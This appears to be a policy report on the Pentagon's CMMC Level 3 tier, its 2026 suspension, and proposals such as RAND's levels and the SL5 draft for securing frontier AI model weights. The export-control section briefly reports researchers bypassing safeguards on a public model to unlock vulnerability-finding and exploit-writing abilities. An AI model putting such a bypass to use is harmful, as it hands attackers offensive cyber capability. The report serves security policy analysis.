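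Before applying for Level 3, a firm had to pass a private Level 2 assessment of the same systems. The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, a government team within the Department's contract management agency, would then check all 24 enhanced requirements and perhaps spot-check some of the 110 Level 2 requirements. A firm could win a contract with 80 percent of the maximum score of 24, as long as it met certain critical requirements. It could therefore miss up to four requirements, but its certification would expire if it didn't fix them within 180 days.

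Moving this work from private assessors to government staff was sensible. A private assessor earns its income from contractors and may know little about how a particular foreign government breaks into networks. But the government team was small. By October 2024 it had assessed only 357 organizations under the baseline, including the Department of Defense's major contractors, and it also had to examine every company that wanted to become a private assessor. The Department warned that limited government resources might affect scheduling.

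The rule was less strict about subcontractors. If a contract required Level 3, a subcontractor that handled CUI needed at least Level 2 with a private assessment. If the Navy had required Level 3 of the sensor company in the earlier example, the machine shop that received the drawing of the submarine sensor's housing could have remained at Level 2, and so could the plating firm below it. Under the rule, a subcontractor's level was supposed to depend on the information it received and the priority of the program. But a prime contractor that did only the minimum would have left the drawing less protected at the shop than on its own server. The lower minimum kept the top level small and spared many small firms its cost, but it also left open the route through the lowest tier that Katie Arrington had warned about in 2019.

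### How many firms, and which ones

The Department always meant Level 3 for a small number of firms. In the 2024 rule it said its own assessors were best suited to a "relatively small subset" of about 220,000 contractors and subcontractors. In 2020 it had expected the enhanced requirements to affect fewer than one percent of its contractors. If that still held, fewer than 2,200 firms would have needed Level 3. Even 1,100 would have meant about 370 government assessments a year, more than the team had completed in total by October 2024.

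The Department's cost estimates are also a rough guide to the number of firms. Its 2019 total of $66 million would cover about 24 small organizations at the $2.7 million it later expected each to spend initially. Either the Department still expected to cover only a few dozen firms, or the 2019 estimate was far too low.

Under the rule, program offices chose a level by considering how critical the program was, how sensitive its information was, and how severe the cyber threat was. Wiley, in *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation* (2026), summarized Level 3 as the level for contractors supporting the Department's "most critical programs and technologies". The three considerations are reasonable, but they do not set a clear threshold, so two program managers could apply them to the same sensor and reach different answers. GAO had to coin its own term, "critical CUI", for the information that would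 trigger Level 3.

Contractors had asked in 2019 who would decide which programs were critical. The decision went to the program manager or the office that needed the work, and the contracting officer would put the chosen level into the solicitation. Few of these officials had much training in choosing a level. In July 2025 the Department's acquisition university began offering senior staff an online course that covered selecting a level, and 18 people had completed it by September. The course was voluntary, and it was only two months old at that point, so the number has probably grown.

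Officials could also waive the assessment when requiring it would threaten competition or delay an urgently needed capability. A waiver is useful if the only maker of an essential component is a small firm that cannot be certified in time. GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the program, because they would let the Department work around the shortage of assessors without fixing it.

Level 3 was to become mandatory late in the rollout. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Phase I began on November 10, 2025, and required only self-assessments. Phase II would have added private assessments at Level 2 a year later. Phase III would have added government assessments at Level 3 in November 2027. Program offices could have asked for Level 3 during Phase II but would not have had to. The Department chose this order so that it would have time to train assessors and firms would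 have time to prepare. As a result, the enhanced protections would not have become a general requirement for its most sensitive unclassified programs until more than eight years after NIST's draft.

There seems to be no published count of the firms that reached Level 3, only figures for Level 2. *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by the compliance software company Secureframe, reports 1,074 Level 2 certificates in March 2026. Since Level 3 required a Level 2 certificate first, almost certainly far fewer firms had reached Level 3.

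### The suspension of July 2026

On July 13, 2026, the Department suspended Phase II, which was due to begin in four months, and put all later stages on hold. Program offices could now require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) reported that program offices had to remove requirements for private Level 2 assessments and government Level 3 assessments from active solicitations and existing contracts. They were to amend solicitations as soon as practicable, and contracts before the next option period or at the next routine modification.

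Contractors still have to meet the 110 baseline requirements, report cyber incidents within 72 hours, assess themselves and confirm their compliance every year. A firm that lies about its security can be sued under the False Claims Act, which penalizes fraud against the government. In June 2026, the Alabama company LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had failed to meet security requirements on two Navy contracts. Government assessors had scored it at minus 170 on a scale from minus 203 to 110. The threat of a lawsuit gives firms a reason to be honest, but LOGZONE's alleged failures lasted almost four years, and the settlement came more than a year after they ended.

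The Department gave cost as its main reason. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the requirements were creating "prohibitive compliance costs and unacceptable bureaucratic burdens", especially for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. Davies cited Small Business Administration estimates that compliance could cost a small firm about $593,800 if it needed a private assessment and about $388,600 if it could assess itself.

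These figures support the complaint about cost better than the remedy. If the two estimates describe similar firms, ending private assessments would save about $205,000, or roughly a third of the total. The firm would still have to spend the rest, much of it probably on meeting the 110 requirements that defense contracts have imposed since the end of 2017. By contrast, the Department estimated in 2021 that an assessment alone would cost from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type.

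The Department also cited a severe shortage of private assessors, and the evidence for this is stronger. It had projected that 8,350 medium-sized and large firms would need private assessments, 4,452 of them in the fourth year. Secureframe counted 103 authorized assessment companies in March 2026. At that number, each company would have had to assess about 43 of those firms in the fourth year, not counting small firms. However, the companies had several years to grow, and GAO had recommended in March that the Department plan for the shortage. The Department agreed, then suspended Phase II four months later.

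The decision was also part of a longer disagreement inside the government. According to *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation*, President Trump's deregulatory agenda in March 2025 listed CMMC among the previous administration's costly regulations, with an impact of $42.26 billion. The Department still completed the contracting rule six months later, but paused implementation less than a year after the first phase began.

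### Why the pause went further at the top

Most of the contractors' objections concerned the broad middle of the program, where they opposed hiring private assessors to confirm that they met the baseline. They were worried about small manufacturers with ordinary CUI. The Department's stated reasons for the suspension concerned the same firms, but the suspension also stopped the planned checks on the few firms with the most sensitive programs.

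Government staff did the Level 3 checks, so the shortage of private assessors was at most an indirect reason to stop them. A firm needed a private assessment before it could apply, but the Department could have sent its own team to check all 134 requirements at a few firms where the need was urgent. Cost was a better reason for a small company facing a $2.7 million bill, but a poor one for a large weapons maker, which could afford the work and often charge the government for it.

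The suspension also affected the two levels differently. At Level 2, CMMC only verified requirements that the Department of Defense's standard security clause already imposed, so Davis Wright Tremaine could describe the pause as changing how contractors demonstrate compliance, not whether they must comply. This description does not fit Level 3 because the standard clause did not include the 24 enhanced requirements. The Department acknowledged in 2024 that Level 3 went beyond existing acquisition rules. When a program office removes Level 3 from a contract, it removes both the assessment and the usual source of the enhanced requirements.

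Before the suspension, the Navy could have planned to require Level 3 for the submarine sensor. After the suspension, the sensor company must meet the 110 baseline requirements on the server that holds the drawings and report its own score. The Navy could presumably still negotiate enhanced requirements in the contract, as SP 800-172 allows. But it would have to write the terms itself and find someone to check them, and the company could reasonably ask why the Navy wanted something the Department had just suspended.

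The Department of War's *About CMMC* states that during the review the Department will still enforce the baseline through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments." Its assessors can still visit the most important contractors, and a serious inspection of the baseline would catch many of the failures that the Inspector General's auditors found in 2019. It would not check for the additional measures in Level 3, which the Department had said were needed to significantly reduce the risk from APTs. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) reported that the Department offered a list of ten basic practices, called "Brilliant at the Basics," as a practical benchmark for the interim.

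The immediate loss of security was probably small, because Level 3 was not yet mandatory and few contracts are likely to have included it. Firms that had already built an isolated network or hired analysts had no reason to give them up immediately. The greater effect is on firms that had not yet spent the money, because they now have a good reason to wait.

Private companies can fill part of the gap at Level 2 but not at Level 3. L3Harris Missile Solutions had already asked its suppliers for proof of certification by July 30, and Secureframe noted that the Department's order did not require prime contractors to drop their own requirements. Firms could also still get private Level 2 assessments. No private assessor can certify a firm at Level 3, so a prime contractor that wants the same assurance about a critical supplier has to arrange its own inspection.

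### The argument over reform

The Department gave a new task force 60 days to review the program. Its members came from the offices for acquisition, intelligence and information technology, among others, and from the SBA and the White House, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Davies declined to name them or say how many there were.

The Department also put seven questions to industry, and the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the government, reprinted them. The Department asked which costs were most prohibitive, which controls reduced risk most, which created the most paperwork for the least benefit, and how it could make better use of commercial security products. It also asked for ways to reduce costs "without degrading the protection of federal data". None of the questions mentioned Level 3 or SP 800-172,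 or distinguished a routine parts order from a submarine sensor. A task force that relied on the answers would learn a lot about the burden on ordinary suppliers but little about the programs that most attract APTs.

More than 1,100 responses arrived. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that Davies said more than half of the respondents favored pausing the program and seeking some reform. This support is weaker than it sounds, because the respondents chose to write in and the majority could include both people who wanted minor changes and people who wanted CMMC abolished.

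Apart from cost, Davies also objected that an assessment shows a firm's security only on the day the assessor visits, while attackers keep changing their methods. Davies wanted continuous checks and more attention to the machines on factory floors, which CMMC largely neglected because it was designed to protect data. The criticism is fair, particularly for a program that inspected firms only once every three years, but it supports adding monitoring between inspections. A firm's own yearly statement is also a check at a single point in time, and the firm makes it without an outside assessor.

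Arrington (2026), in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Defense One, August 17), defended the program and argued that this was not the time to loosen the standard. She had led CMMC at its start and later served as the Department's chief information officer, so she was defending her own work, but she also knew why the Department had created the program. The 2019 audit had found serious failings at firms that vouched for their own compliance with the baseline, and the suspension made self-assessment the main check again. Self-assessment is now somewhat stronger than at the time of the audit, because firms must record their results with the Department and affirm them every year.

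Ten days before Arrington's article, IEH Corporation, which makes connectors used in the Patriot and THAAD missile defense systems, disclosed that an attacker had used phishing to get into an employee's email account. The attacker could have seen engineering documents, although the company found no evidence that anyone had taken data. The incident shows that a small company can hold material related to important weapons in an ordinary email account, though nothing in the disclosure shows that certification would have prevented the break-in.

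The Cyber AB, the private body that authorizes CMMC assessors, told the task force that the program's market-based approach was "the converse of bureaucracy", but it supported cutting unnecessary cost and duplicate paperwork. Its position depends on private assessments continuing. But the assessors also asked Davies how the Department would prove that contractors were following federal policy, and Davies conceded that this was "something that we need to resolve".

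EDUCAUSE, which represents universities, told the Department that more flexible requirements would make compliance easier, and asked for better access to its experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). Several industry groups and the SBA's advocates made a more basic complaint, that the Department did not label CUI clearly or consistently. Prime contractors then imposed CMMC on suppliers that might never handle CUI. The Inspector General had found the same labeling problem in 2019. Better labeling would help both sides of the argument, since it would reduce the number of firms that need any certification and make it easier to see which ones hold the most sensitive material.

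Congress also focused on small firms. In July the House passed a defense bill that called for a briefing on how CMMC affected them. A Senate bill proposed grants of up to $100,000 toward Level 2 assessments. Its total budget of $50 million would cover 500 firms at the maximum amount. Neither bill had become law by late August.

The task force was due to report by mid-September, though Secureframe thought early October was possible. On October 27, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-standing problems. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Department had restored, replaced or abandoned Level 3 assessments.

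## Proposals to require top-tier security of frontier AI developers, 2024 to 2026

While the Defense Department built and then suspended a top tier of security for contractors, researchers argued that a handful of AI companies needed protection at least as strong. These companies, called frontier AI developers, train models at or near the highest capability of the time. The argument centers on a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

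### Model weights and RAND's five levels

Stolen weights are more immediately useful than most stolen defense information. A foreign state that copies the drawings of a submarine sensor still has to build the sensor, but one that copies a model's weights needs only enough suitable computers to run the model. It avoids the cost of training, and it also escapes the developer's safeguards because the developer cannot see how anyone uses the copy or cut off access to it.

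A developer has commercial reasons to prevent theft. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report for the research organization RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) doubted that those reasons were enough. Much of the harm from a theft would fall on the public, and a company racing its competitors may see security as a burden that slows it down. They conceded that future risks are hard to assess because AI, unlike nuclear power, has little precedent for a security lapse at a private company doing great harm to society.

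The weights of the best models would probably qualify as a high-value asset if they were federal information, but a private company's weights are not federal information.

RAND researchers proposed a separate scale for AI in 2024, in *Securing AI Model Weights*. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer, estimated how feasible each one was, and defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

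| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND also proposed measures for reaching each level, but only as preliminary benchmarks. If a developer adopted every measure for Level 4, the evidence that it could withstand an ordinary state operation would be expert judgment, which is weaker than a test.

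The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to protect unreleased weights with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide for organizations of all kinds, "or an approximate equivalent such as NIST SP 800-172". The two are only loosely equivalent, since NIST wrote SP 800-172, the contractor standard, specifically to counter APTs. A developer can adopt the enhanced requirements voluntarily, but it would have to select them and fill in their blanks itself, because no agency would do so.

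### The SL5 standard

Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

That description comes from Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft dated March 2026 and published in May. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort whose technical group has about 100 members, including engineers from AI developers, government security specialists and data center operators. They thank, among others, OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though they note that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of the draft.

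The task force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 protections into effect within six months of deciding to, but it is not asking them to adopt SL5 now. The draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings, chips with the right security features, and programs for vetting staff.

Even this schedule may be too slow for the draft's main example, a developer close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors. In a May 2025 talk, *Security* (2025), Thiergart had said the task force was aiming for three years or less. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the current path, developers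 will likely automate AI research before they reach SL5.

Under the draft, a developer sets its own capability thresholds, and models that pass them become "covered models". The developer keeps these models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights sit in more isolated areas called weight enclaves, each in a single facility. Everything that needs direct access to the weights, including training and running the model, takes place in an enclave. Engineers have to write and test code elsewhere and sign it cryptographically before it goes into an enclave.

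The enclave's last defense is a physical limit on how fast data can leave, which should prevent theft of the weights even if an intruder gets past everything else unnoticed. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out at most 100 kilobytes a second, copying them would take about 230 days, even if the thief used the whole connection. The same connection could carry roughly 17,000 English words a second, which is plenty for a research team but not for millions of customers. The draft does not set the limit, because it depends on the size of the model and the threat. The method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that legitimately has to leave.

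The facilities would follow many of the government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Shielding would stop radio signals from leaking out, and nobody could bring in a wireless device. At least two authorized people would have to be present at all times. The developer would rescreen people with the highest level of access every 13 months.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of controls for federal agencies. They reprinted about 40 controls word for word, added guidance for AI developers, and filled in some of the blanks. The overlay is partial, and later versions will build on the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

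SP 800-172 draws on the same catalog, so several measures that contractors disputed in 2019 reappear in stricter form. The two-person rule applies mainly to operations on covered models. For diversity, every connection between sites must have at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers. The weights must be isolated both physically and logically, the combination that NIST had stopped requiring of all covered contractors.

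SP 800-172 and the SL5 draft differ most in who makes the decisions. Under SP 800-172, federal agencies make them. Under the SL5 draft, the developer decides which models are covered and fills in whatever the task force left open, and its own security chief or site manager certifies the buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification as an open question.

The draft contains no cost estimate, not even a rough one like the Department's in 2019. Thiergart and colleagues' main warning about lost productivity is that training one model across several distant sites may be infeasible, because large amounts of data would have to be carried between enclaves on encrypted disks. They speculate that some kinds of training could continue with one delivery of disks a day.

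The greatest cost may be lost sales. SL5 requires a network without outside connections, so a developer could not sell ordinary online access to a covered model. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of the most advanced models to come increasingly from their use in a developer's own research. If they are wrong, a developer that designated its best-selling model would lose that revenue, so it would have a strong incentive to set its thresholds just above its products.

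Some of the requirements may be impossible to meet today. Commercial AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, and existing methods cannot reliably detect when a sophisticated attacker has tampered with training data. Private companies may also be unable to vet staff thoroughly enough without the government's help. Developers probably cannot solve these problems alone, which supports the case for the national effort that Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, later proposed in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

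### RAND's four options

Thiergart and colleagues let each developer decide whether to adopt SL5. Mitch and colleagues asked how government or industry could get developers to adopt stronger security. They studied US programs that make private organizations protect dangerous or sensitive things, such as nuclear plants, chemicals, health records and payment cards. They counted seven programs, though their overview lists eight, including the Defense Department's security clause for contractors. They also held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025.

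The study acknowledges gaps in its evidence. Its interviews included relatively few current employees of AI developers, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during a change of administration. Little public data existed on how secure the organizations in each program were. The study therefore provides better evidence about what makes companies comply than about what keeps attackers out.

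Mitch and colleagues concluded that self-assessment alone does not ensure compliance, citing the Inspector General's 2019 audit of contractors and similar results from audits of health care organizations.

Mitch and colleagues also emphasized proportionality, which means fitting requirements to an organization's risk and its capacity to meet them. The program for chemical plants did this by covering only sites with certain quantities of dangerous chemicals and letting each site propose its own way of meeting the goals. A start-up with 60 employees might train an AI model as dangerous as a large company's, which would justify the strictest requirements, but have the capacity to meet only lighter ones. Mitch and colleagues acknowledged that proportionality is hard to get right, especially for small businesses.

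They developed four options and rated each one. Their ratings show how well an option minimizes the burden on industry, which the last column here restates as the burden itself:

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
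| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

The ratings are judgments, and not entirely consistent ones. In another comparison, Mitch and colleagues call the burden of industry certification moderate.

Under the mandatory option, Congress would pass a law and an institute in the Commerce Department would enforce it. The law would sort developers into three tiers by how much computation they used to train their models, with the top tier starting above 10^26 operations. Developers in the top tier would submit a security plan and undergo regular audits and government break-in tests. All developers under the law would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline contractors have.

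Fines for critical failures would start at $10 million, with perhaps another $5 million for each day the problem continued. Mitch and colleagues would cap the total at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent. At that rate, a young developer with $100 million in revenue would pay at most $2 million, a fifth of the starting fine. The institute could also halt the training of new models, which would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

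The mandatory option, as Mitch and colleagues describe it, aims for SL3 and SL4 on RAND's scale, so it would not be designed to stop the top-priority operations that SL5 is meant to stop. Authorization for federal use would require the equivalent of SL5 from developers whose models handle secret and top secret data. Mitch and colleagues still rate the mandatory option highest for security. This makes sense if the rating reflects protection across the whole industry, since the law would cover every high-risk developer, while authorization would cover only those that sell to the government.

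Authorization for federal use is the option most like the contractor route, because the government makes security a condition of doing business with it, sets the tier based on what it uses the product for, and has outside assessors check the supplier. It would also close a gap that Mitch and colleagues identified, which is that developers can serve the government without applying all the required controls to the systems on which they build their models. This is possible because federal agencies already use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through approved cloud services.

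The weakness of this route is that the tier depends on the government's data, not on the danger of the model. A developer could train the most capable model in the world, sell it to agencies only for personnel paperwork, and need no more than Level 3. If it sold nothing to the government, it would have no obligations. Mitch and colleagues worried that strict requirements could drive developers away from federal work. Disputes over other terms could also drive them away. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic was in a legal battle with the Defense Department over what the Department could use its models for.

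Self-regulation with government help has the lowest ratings for security and compliance, but parts of it could strengthen the other options. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to the government's break-in tests and staff vetting programs. The SL5 Task Force doubts that private companies can solve some problems alone, including vetting.

### Rules that already single out developers

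Three recent US measures use different tests to decide which developers they cover:

| Measure | Test for inclusion | Developers covered | Security demanded | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export rule on model weights, January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations in training, with exemptions linked to public models | Probably few | Conditions for storing weights abroad | Export-control law, but the government does not enforce the rule |
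| Section 1513 of the defense authorization act, December 2025 | Developing, deploying, storing or hosting AI for the Defense Department | Depends on contracts | A framework that the Department has to write | Contract terms |
| Commerce Department letter, June 2026 | Two models named in the letter | One | No protection against theft | Export-control law, for 18 days |

The January 2025 rule came closest to selecting developers by how powerful their models were. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that it exempted weights that anyone could download and private models less powerful than the best public ones. These exemptions were sensible, because guarding a model's weights achieves little if an equally good model is free online. They also meant that a developer's obligations could end because a competitor published a better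 model. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Congress instead chose to set security requirements through defense contracting. Section 1513, "Physical and cybersecurity procurement requirements for artificial intelligence systems", became law on December 18, 2025, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The section requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) reports that the Department must then add the framework to its acquisition regulations and to CMMC.

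Coverage depends on having a defense contract, regardless of what the model can do. A small firm that hosts a program for scheduling truck repairs could be covered, while a frontier developer with no defense work would not be. The Department can partly correct for this because the law directs it to tailor the requirements by weighing costs against benefits. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, says the framework will cover tampering, supply chains, and the theft of systems and data. The framework will also factor in the risk of slowing progress, which gives AI companies an argument against the most burdensome measures.

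The law firm Freshfields expects the pattern seen with earlier contractor security requirements to repeat. Its *AI supply chain and security* says that some contractors accepted those requirements without taking the time to understand them, while those that invested early gained a competitive advantage. ND-ISAC had warned of such an advantage in 2019.

The suspension of CMMC's later stages has made section 1513 harder to carry out. The Department can still write AI requirements into contracts, but it would have to rely on developers' own assessments or send government staff to assess compliance. Congress also ordered a review of how the Department secures its AI systems. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, the findings were due by August 31, 2026.

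### Export controls on a single company

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic alone. The department's letter required the company to get a license before giving any foreign person, including employees working in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Fable was the public version of Mythos, with added safeguards. According to press reports summarized by Mayer Brown, researchers had found a way around those safeguards that gave users access to the model's ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

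HSF Kramer reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Officials gave somewhat different accounts of the decision. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) quoted a senior official who blamed Anthropic's response to the concerns. S&P Global reported that Kessler, the department's export-control chief, told Congress the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Kessler said another part of the department was responsible for assessing models, and cited NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST had left such judgments about contractors to other agencies.

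On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos to organizations on an approved list. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners the same day, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the remaining controls on both Anthropic models on June 30.

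The legal basis was disputed. The department had held for years that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill pending in Congress would give it power over remote access. Mayer Brown's lawyers argued that the letter assumed the department already had this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Rep. Liccardo wrote to the department on June 18 that its action raised important questions for the whole US AI industry (*Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

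Other developers could not tell from the letter what would bring them under the same controls. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the letter targeted two models by name, whereas the department usually assigns items to categories on a control list. Mayer Brown suggested that the department could publish such a category once it had identified the technical features that concerned it. Contractors had similarly asked NIST in 2019 to define "critical program".

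As a security measure, the letter covered very little. It restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to protect the weights from theft, so the company could have complied while keeping the weights on a poorly guarded server. Barring foreign employees might have removed a few potential insider threats, but also engineers who helped defend the system.

The letter was also a sharp change from the executive order President Trump had signed ten days earlier, which set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on releasing frontier models. When OpenAI limited its own release at the government's request, it called this a "short-term step" while the two sides worked out a repeatable process.

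### What developers say

Many developers have promised stricter security as their models become more capable. In August 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared their published policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that every policy it studied included a commitment to secure model weights against the risks of more dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons or automating AI research.

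Some companies have already acted on these promises. Mitch and colleagues note that Anthropic announced stronger protections in May 2025, when it could not rule out that its latest model might help someone develop biological weapons. Google did so after finding that a version of Gemini was nearing the point where it could help users carry out damaging cyberattacks. Not every company accepted the premise. Meta's chief AI scientist at the time called fears of societal threats from AI "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023.

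It is hard to tell how secure any developer is. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft based their security frameworks on different mixtures of standards, including NIST's catalog and RAND's levels. No developer seems to have a public, independently checked rating on RAND's scale. The Institute for Security and Technology says current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5, so a developer could be at SL4 or well below it.

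OpenAI has supported building a national regulatory system from existing measures. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists three state laws or bills (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) and developers' voluntary testing with the government as building blocks. It also notes that US companies have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published an open letter asking for more regulation to block the unsafe public release of powerful models. By the middle of that month, the government had restricted two of Anthropic's models.

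These positions mostly concern how developers test and release models. They do not show support for mandatory SL5, and neither does helping to write a draft that lets each developer decide whether to adopt SL5. Semafor reported that the heads of frontier developers did not want government control of their releases to slow them down in the global race. They would probably object more strongly to a rule that kept their best models off the internet.

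## How far the contractor precedent carries over to AI developers

A frontier AI developer resembles a contractor on a critical program because both keep something on their own computers that a foreign state would try hard to steal. Mitch and colleagues drew lessons for AI from the Defense Department's security clause, which imposes the baseline requirements. Extending the comparison to the top tier, Level 3, requires more inference because the Department suspended it before there were results to learn from. The contractor case provides reasons for choosing whom to cover and a record of firms' objections, but almost no evidence on whether a strict tier prevents theft.

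### The case for a short list

A few AI developers hold a larger share of what attackers want than a few defense contractors do. A submarine's secrets are spread across thousands of drawings and test reports at many firms, so breaking into one firm yields only some of them. A thief who copies an AI model's weights, which are a single set of files, has the whole model. Few companies can train a frontier model, so the government would be choosing among perhaps a dozen developers instead of 220,000 contractors and subcontractors.

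The list would have to include every developer close to the frontier, though, not just one or two. A spy who wants a powerful AI model can probably make do with the second or third best, whereas the design of a particular missile has to be stolen from a firm that holds it. If the government protected only the leading developer, attackers would have good reason to try the runner-up.

A short list also requires fewer assessors, who are scarce. The federal law on health records covers more than a million organizations, and Mitch and colleagues report that the staff who investigate violations shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 and at one point numbered just 60. The program that approves cloud services for federal agencies fell so far behind that some agencies used unapproved services. CMMC was also heading for a shortage of assessors. In the payment card industry, some automated tools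 that check merchants' security missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

Mitch and colleagues thought a regulator with only a few AI developers to oversee could work with each one directly and tailor its oversight. If ten developers each needed a three-month inspection by 20 people every year, the work would take 50 full-time inspectors, fewer than the health program had at its lowest point. These inspectors would be much harder to hire, because few people can judge whether a network would withstand a foreign intelligence service. The government could plausibly find 50, but it could not find enough to inspect thousands of firms.

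Frontier AI developers can afford enhanced security far more easily than small defense contractors can. The Defense Department estimates that Level 3 initially costs $2.7 million, which is 27 percent of a year's revenue for a contractor that takes in $10 million. According to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which works out to $2.7 million about every 21 minutes.

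But nobody is proposing that AI developers stop at Level 3. SL5 would cost far more, though it was published without a cost estimate. If it cost a thousand times as much as Level 3, the total would be $2.7 billion, or about 16 percent of Anthropic's revenue for that quarter. Anthropic could probably raise the money, but it did not have it to spare, because the same filing showed an operating loss of $567 million. A start-up with one very capable model might not be able to raise it.

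Slower research could harm a developer more than the expense of the buildings. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for RAND on how developers could protect their research ideas, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) expected the two highest levels of security to "fundamentally reshape how organizations operate". At the highest, researchers could not work on protected ideas from home, would face limits on travel and might have to live on site. Nobody could work in two of the most sensitive areas at once, although AI research often depends on combining ideas from several areas.

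If such rules slowed research by 10 percent, a developer would lose about five weeks a year, a serious loss when its rivals are only months behind. A contractor under Level 3 might also work more slowly, but its customer has asked for the extra security and can adjust the schedule, while an AI developer's customers can go to a competitor. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justified the cost in a particular organization.

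### The same model in several hands

In 2019, Katie Arrington warned that adversaries were targeting the lowest tier of defense suppliers. For AI, the equivalent risk depends on who besides the developer holds the weights. A cloud company may run the model in its data centers, a customer may run it on its own premises, and an outside evaluator may receive a copy for testing. Other suppliers never hold the weights but can use the model, see some of the developer's code, or learn about its training methods. A list that names only developers does not cover any of these companies unless it makes the developers responsible for them.

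Several incidents in 2026 involved suppliers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes the best-documented breach of a developer. Malicious code in TanStack, a common open-source library, infected two employees' devices in May. The attackers used it to take a limited number of credentials from the company's internal code repositories. Those repositories also contained the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced them and told Mac users to update their apps.

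OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its intellectual property or users' data. It had already begun installing controls that would have blocked the infected download, but the two devices did not have them yet. This account comes from OpenAI itself, though the company hired an outside forensics firm and admitted that the controls were missing. The attack succeeded because of a gap in ordinary security, much like the failure to patch computers that auditors found at defense contractors.

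A few weeks earlier, attackers had hit Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company was one of thousands affected when hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. An extortion gang claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor. Unconfirmed reports said the data included customers' datasets and information about their secret projects. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

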